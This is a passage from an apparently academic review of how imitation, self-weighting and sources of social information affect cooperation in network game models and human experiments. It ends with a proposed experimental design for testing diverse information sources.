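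A cooperating hub that rarely revises its strategy keeps cooperating long enough for its neighbours to copy it. Meng and colleagues found that when hubs revise less often than others, a cooperator has, on average, more than one extra cooperating neighbour compared with a defector. The difference is exactly one when everyone revises at the same rate, and less than one when hubs revise more often.

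Self-weight slows hubs down in the same way. If payoffs have no influence, a hub that gives itself 90 per cent of the weight changes its strategy a tenth as often as one that ignores itself. But self-weight also makes a cooperating hub compete with its direct neighbours, who benefit from its cooperation. This probably explains why a moderate self-weight hurts cooperation and a very high one helps it, since the slowdown becomes extreme only near the top of the range. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) reports that suitable self-weights can make cooperation much easier, especially when people have many neighbours.

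The study of differing learners also considers self-weights that depend on strategy. If cooperators give themselves more weight than defectors do, selection favours cooperation almost regardless of the payoffs. This has little to do with the quality of anyone's information. Cooperators are less likely to give up their strategy, which would favour any strategy whose followers were equally reluctant to switch. By contrast, the critical ratio on a regular network is the same whether cooperators sample four neighbours and defectors two, or the other way round.

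### Evidence from GitHub

The same study looks for these patterns on GitHub, a website where programmers share and jointly develop software. It uses a week of activity to build a network of 464,853 developers and treats the best-connected 5 per cent, 23,243 people, as hubs. It then examines what the hubs and their collaborators did the following day, 12 February 2025.

A hub's social information is the number of its collaborators whose work it bookmarked or reviewed that day. Its self-weight is estimated from how consistently it behaved across projects and how often it rejected outsiders' proposed changes. Cooperation means working on projects that belong to somebody else. The study reports the average level of cooperation among each hub's collaborators:

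| Hub's social information | Low self-weight | High self-weight |
|---|---|---|
| None that day | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Some | 0.444 | 0.544 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction. As in the model, cooperation first fell and then rose as the hub's self-weight increased. However, in comparisons of hubs within the same owner's projects, adjusted for their number of links and recent activity, only the association with self-weight remained clear. The estimate for social information stayed imprecise even when developers had three days to observe their collaborators.

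The measures also match the quantities in the model only loosely. A maintainer who rejects many outside changes may have high standards or a popular project, and neither implies that the maintainer gives more weight to their own payoff. The data contain no payoffs and do not show whether anyone imitated anyone else. The measures of social information and cooperation may even reflect the same event, because a collaborator who contributes to someone else's project also gives the hub something to review.

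The comparison is observational, so it can't show that firm hubs make their collaborators more cooperative. Active, well-run projects might attract both firm hubs and cooperative collaborators. The GitHub data are consistent with the prediction about self-weight, but they don't test whether people learn the way the model assumes.

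## What people do with information about others

In the models, learners see what others earn and tend to copy those who earn more. Diverse sources help cooperators only because of this tendency. Without it, Lin and colleagues' model would give the same result whether two role models came from one group or two. Experiments only partly support the assumption that people copy higher earners. Others' earnings do influence people, but random changes, habit and people's own results seem to matter at least as much.

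### Imitation on a small grid

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, recreated the standard model with 400 German students in place of simulated players. The students played in groups of 16 on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, they made a single choice, to cooperate with all four neighbours or with none. The game was equivalent to a donation game with a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10 cents, plus a fixed 10 cents per neighbour. After each round, players saw their own choice and payoff and those of each neighbour. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten.

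As the models assume, players were more likely to switch when the best-paid neighbour with the other strategy out-earned them by more. The fitted intensity of selection was 1.2, which Traulsen and colleagues consider high enough that results for weak selection may not always apply. Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators.

However, players also switched when they had nobody to imitate. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, cooperators turned to defection with probability 0.28 and defectors to cooperation with probability 0.25. The first figure comes from only 45 situations and the second from 1,400. Most models of imitation assume that such spontaneous changes are rare or absent.

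At the start, 62 per cent of choices matched the rule "copy the best", but a player who chose at random would match it half the time. In their simulation, Traulsen and colleagues therefore assume that for each of the 38 per cent of choices that broke the rule, another matched it by luck, which leaves 24 per cent for real imitation. The share of mismatches fell by about 4 per cent per round, so by the last decision the same reasoning gives about 69 per cent for real imitation. Even that figure may be too high, because the best-paid neighbour was usually a defector, and anyone who had come to prefer defection for other reasons would also seem to be copying the best.

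Cooperation started at about 70 per cent with both fixed and changing neighbours, then declined, with no significant difference between the two. Traulsen and colleagues explain that frequent random changes prevent stable clusters of cooperators. But in theory the network also could not help much in this game, because the benefit was only three times the cost, and the exact death-birth condition for 16 people with four neighbours each requires a ratio of 7.

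### Showing and hiding payoffs

Researchers can separate imitation of success from other reasons for switching by hiding payoffs. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people in Brussels, mostly students, play 50 rounds on the same kind of grid. All saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw what each neighbour had earned.

Seeing their neighbours' payoffs affected players' behaviour. According to the fitted model, a player whose neighbours had earned the same amount switched with a probability of about 0.29, whether or not payoffs were visible. If the neighbours had earned ten points more, the probability was 0.44 when players could see this and 0.35 when they couldn't. The probability rose even when payoffs were hidden, probably because a player who earns less than the neighbours also has other reasons to switch, such as low earnings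 or several defecting neighbours.

Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people imitate more successful neighbours when they have the information to do so. They concede that seeing a richer neighbour might simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. They also treat each decision as a separate data point in their statistics, although the players formed only nine groups and influenced each other within them. The evidence is therefore weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

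A player's own previous choice was a much better predictor of cooperation. Having cooperated in the previous round raised the chance of cooperating again by 35 percentage points, while each additional cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3. Earlier experimenters had called this pattern "moody conditional cooperation", because a player's response to others depends on what the player has just done. On this view, people may not need to know their neighbours' payoffs to decide whether to cooperate.

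Seeing payoffs did not increase cooperation, which fell from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent in both conditions. The distributions of cooperation across players did not differ significantly, though the analysis of individual decisions found somewhat less cooperation when payoffs were visible. Grujić and Lenaerts had expected 45 to 60 per cent, because their benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 exceeded the number of neighbours. But that rule, b/c > k, is for large populations. For 16 people, the threshold is again 7, and it rises to about 14 if learners give their own payoff the same weight as each neighbour's, so the exact theory gave little reason to expect cooperation to succeed here either.

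Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), in *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, fitted a learning model to choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that naive imitation "may be negligible". Imitation should produce more cooperation in spatial structures than in unstructured groups, but they found the opposite with some neighbourhoods.

In Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment, as Grujić and Lenaerts describe it, some participants saw each neighbour's payoff, while others saw only the average payoffs of the cooperators and the defectors around them. Learners in the model of Wang, Perc and colleagues use averages of this kind, which greatly helps cooperation compared with consulting one random neighbour. Kirchkamp and Nagel found no difference between the two displays. Grujić and Lenaerts object that both displays contained payoffs, so participants could have imitated success in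 either case. This criticism of the comparison is fair, but it doesn't explain why imitation also contributed so little to the fitted learning model.

### Learning from one's own results

People can change their behaviour without copying anyone. In reinforcement learning, they repeat what has worked for them before. In best-response learning, they choose the action that would have earned them the most against their neighbours' latest choices. In a social dilemma, both can lead to defection, and the resulting behaviour looks much like imitation of successful defectors. *No imitation*, an earlier working paper by Kirchkamp and Nagel, aimed to distinguish imitation from reinforcement and reciprocity, and found that imitation was often negligible.

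Recording what people look at helps distinguish these explanations. In *Learning in Network Games*, Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2012) had 224 students play 20 rounds in networks of eight. In the main treatments, 136 of them saw nothing by default, not even their own payoff, and paid a small fee for each piece of information. The vast majority were reinforcement or best-response learners. When Kovářík and colleagues used only the choices, their estimates favoured some learning rules that participants could not have followed, because they had never looked at the necessary information. The same problem could affect any study that infers imitation from choices alone, including those on grids.

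The game rewarded neighbours for choosing different actions, so it was not a social dilemma, and copying a successful neighbour would often have been a mistake. People may imitate more when cooperation is at stake, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) found a similar pattern in a public goods game with 616 Swiss participants. Such experiments usually show people both their own payoffs and their group's decisions, but the researchers separated the two. They argue that learning what benefits oneself matters more than a fair-minded readiness to cooperate when others do. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) likewise conclude that people "learn to help themselves".

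Learning may not explain every decline in cooperation outside the laboratory. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed joint-loan borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. If a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Sabin and colleagues attribute much of the long-term decline in cooperation to departures from rational behaviour that varied over time, not to people gradually learning what benefited them. They did not vary what borrowers knew about each other, so the study can't show whether different information would have slowed the decline.

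### When people see who succeeds

In the models, attention to payoffs usually helps cooperation, but in experiments, people who give more attention to successful peers tend to cooperate less.

In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) first let 200 people in groups of five buy up to four pieces of information per round about their fellow members. Each piece was one member's last choice or last payoff. Nearly 87 per cent of requests were for either the choices of all four peers or the choices and payoffs of two. Many people had a stable preference across games. Of the 145 who requested information in all three types of social game, 69 mostly looked at choices in each one and 23 mostly looked at success.

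A month later, van den Berg and colleagues sorted 160 of the participants into new groups: 16 of people who focused on choices, eight of people who focused on success and eight mixed. In a social dilemma lasting 20 rounds, the groups focused on choices cooperated significantly more than those focused on success, and earned more as a result. The two types of group started out about equally cooperative, with 36 per cent of members cooperating in the first round in the groups focused on choices and 35 per cent in those focused on success.

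People who saw payoffs switched strategies more often if the other strategy had earned more, which in a social dilemma usually means switching to defection. Cooperators who saw only choices were more likely to keep cooperating if more of their peers had cooperated. Defectors who saw only choices switched to cooperation 35 per cent of the time, however many cooperators they saw, compared with 16 per cent when they had requested no information. Looking at others may have encouraged them to switch, or defectors who were already thinking of switching may have been more likely to look.

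Simulations based on these responses reproduced the gap in cooperation, which supports van den Berg and colleagues' view that the learning style caused it. But the two styles also differed in how many people were consulted. With a limit of four pieces of information, those who wanted payoffs could learn about two peers, and those who wanted only choices could learn about four.

*Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) reports the most discouraging results. Participants in a public goods game could contribute up to 20 units per round, and what they could see about others varied by treatment. By the final round, the median contribution was below 3 units in every treatment with information, and it was zero in five of the eight treatments designed to study social learning. Social information never increased cooperation. Cooperation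 was lowest when people could see how the most successful individuals behaved, because those individuals contributed less and others copied them.

The results of an online experiment in *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* also fit copying higher earners better than copying the majority or prestigious people, though the effect was small. The experiment gives weaker evidence that seeing peers' contributions lowers cooperation. The tendency to copy higher earners varies between populations. *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* reports that Chinese participants leaned towards behaviour that earned more, while British participants tended to cooperate if enough of their peers did.

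Information about others can increase cooperation as well as reduce it. In a pilot study of route choice, *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others' Choice in Reducing Traffic*, learning what others had chosen reduced cooperation when payoffs were public but increased it when they were private. In *Know Thy Neighbor*, players could form new links and find out how a potential partner had just behaved. When this information was free, about three-quarters of decisions in the last five rounds were cooperative, compared with two-fifths when it was expensive. In this game the information helped players judge potential partners, so a reputation for cooperating became valuable.

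### Does this count against diverse sources?

These findings suggest an objection to the theory. If people copy success, and defectors usually do best in a social dilemma, then showing people more examples of success from more places might teach them to defect faster.

The obvious reply is that the experiments vary the kind of information, not the number of separate groups it comes from. This holds for the study by van den Berg and colleagues, where all the information a participant could buy was about members of a single group, so D was zero in both types of group. When D is zero, payoff-based imitation doesn't help cooperation in Lin and colleagues' linear public goods game either, so poor results for success-based learners are what one would expect from the model.

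The reply works less well for the experiments on grids, where a player's neighbours already count as fully diverse sources and showing their payoffs still didn't help. But the small number of players put the critical ratio above the one that Grujić and Lenaerts used, so the experiments on the two grids neither refute nor support the theory. Even with a higher benefit, spontaneous changes as frequent as those in Traulsen and colleagues' study could hide any effect of the network.

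Economists have come closer to varying the source of information. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, studied markets in which firms choose how much to produce. All firms in a market sell at the same price. As long as that price exceeds the cost of production, the firm that produces most earns most, but its output lowers the price for everyone, much as a defector gains at the expense of cooperators who share a public good. Copying the top earner in one's own market therefore helps to drive profits down, whereas a successful firm in another market may be profitable because its competitors limit their output.

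Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that whom people imitate matters more than how they imitate, which is similar to the argument for diversity. But according to Grujić and Lenaerts' summary, the evidence of imitation came from people who could see how their own competitors were doing. If people respond less to those they don't compete with, peers from separate groups might have less influence than the model assumes. The comparison is imperfect, because the learner in Lin and colleagues' model belongs to both groups and so plays with both peers.

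### A direct test

Lin and colleagues propose experiments that vary how many groups people consult and how many peers they see in each. None of the experiments above does this. The earlier work on copying successful groups is about which groups people imitate, not how many they consult.

A simple version could use 16 people on a four-by-four grid, with each row and each column forming a group. Each person would belong to two groups of four, and any two groups would share at most one person. In each round, participants would make one choice for both of their public goods games, then see the choices and average payoffs of a few randomly selected peers. The main comparison would be between seeing two peers from one group and seeing one peer from each of two groups. The number of peers and the kind of information would be the same, so only the source of the information would differ.

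A third treatment, with two peers from each group, would test the more surprising prediction that consulting more people can make cooperation harder. For this grid, the random-walk method described earlier gives the following critical multiplication factors under weak selection:

| What participants see | Own payoff ignored | Own payoff weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Two peers from one group | 5.0 | 5.0 |
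| One peer from each of two groups | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Two peers from each of two groups | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The dilemma ends at a factor of 4. If participants ignore their own payoff, a factor of 3.2 should favour cooperation only in the second treatment. If they weigh it equally with others' payoffs, the second treatment loses its advantage over the third, and almost no factor below 4 would favour cooperation in any treatment. The experimenters would therefore have to hide participants' own payoffs until the end, as Kovářík and colleagues did by default, or recruit a much larger population.

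Each treatment should also have a version in which peers' payoffs are hidden. Participants who see one peer from each group learn something about both groups, and might cooperate more because they can respond to cooperation in either. If diverse sources increased cooperation just as much with payoffs hidden, participants could not be cooperating more because they imitate successful peers.

The share of cooperators alone would be a poor measure, since the critical values assume weak selection and no spontaneous changes. Rounds in which a participant sees one cooperator and one defector would provide a more sensitive one. The experimenters could check how often the cooperator had earned more and which of the two the participant followed. The theory requires that cooperators compare better with defectors from another group than with those from their own, and that participants respond to that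 difference. If overall cooperation did not change, these two measurements would show which requirement had not been met.

Such a test would need many sessions, because the 16 people in a session influence one another and so count as one independent observation of the group's cooperation. Traulsen and colleagues ran 25 sessions for two treatments. At the same average number of sessions per treatment, three treatments, each run with and without payoffs, would require 75 sessions and 1,200 participants. A first study could reasonably drop the third treatment and test only whether two peers from different groups have a different effect from two peers in the same group.
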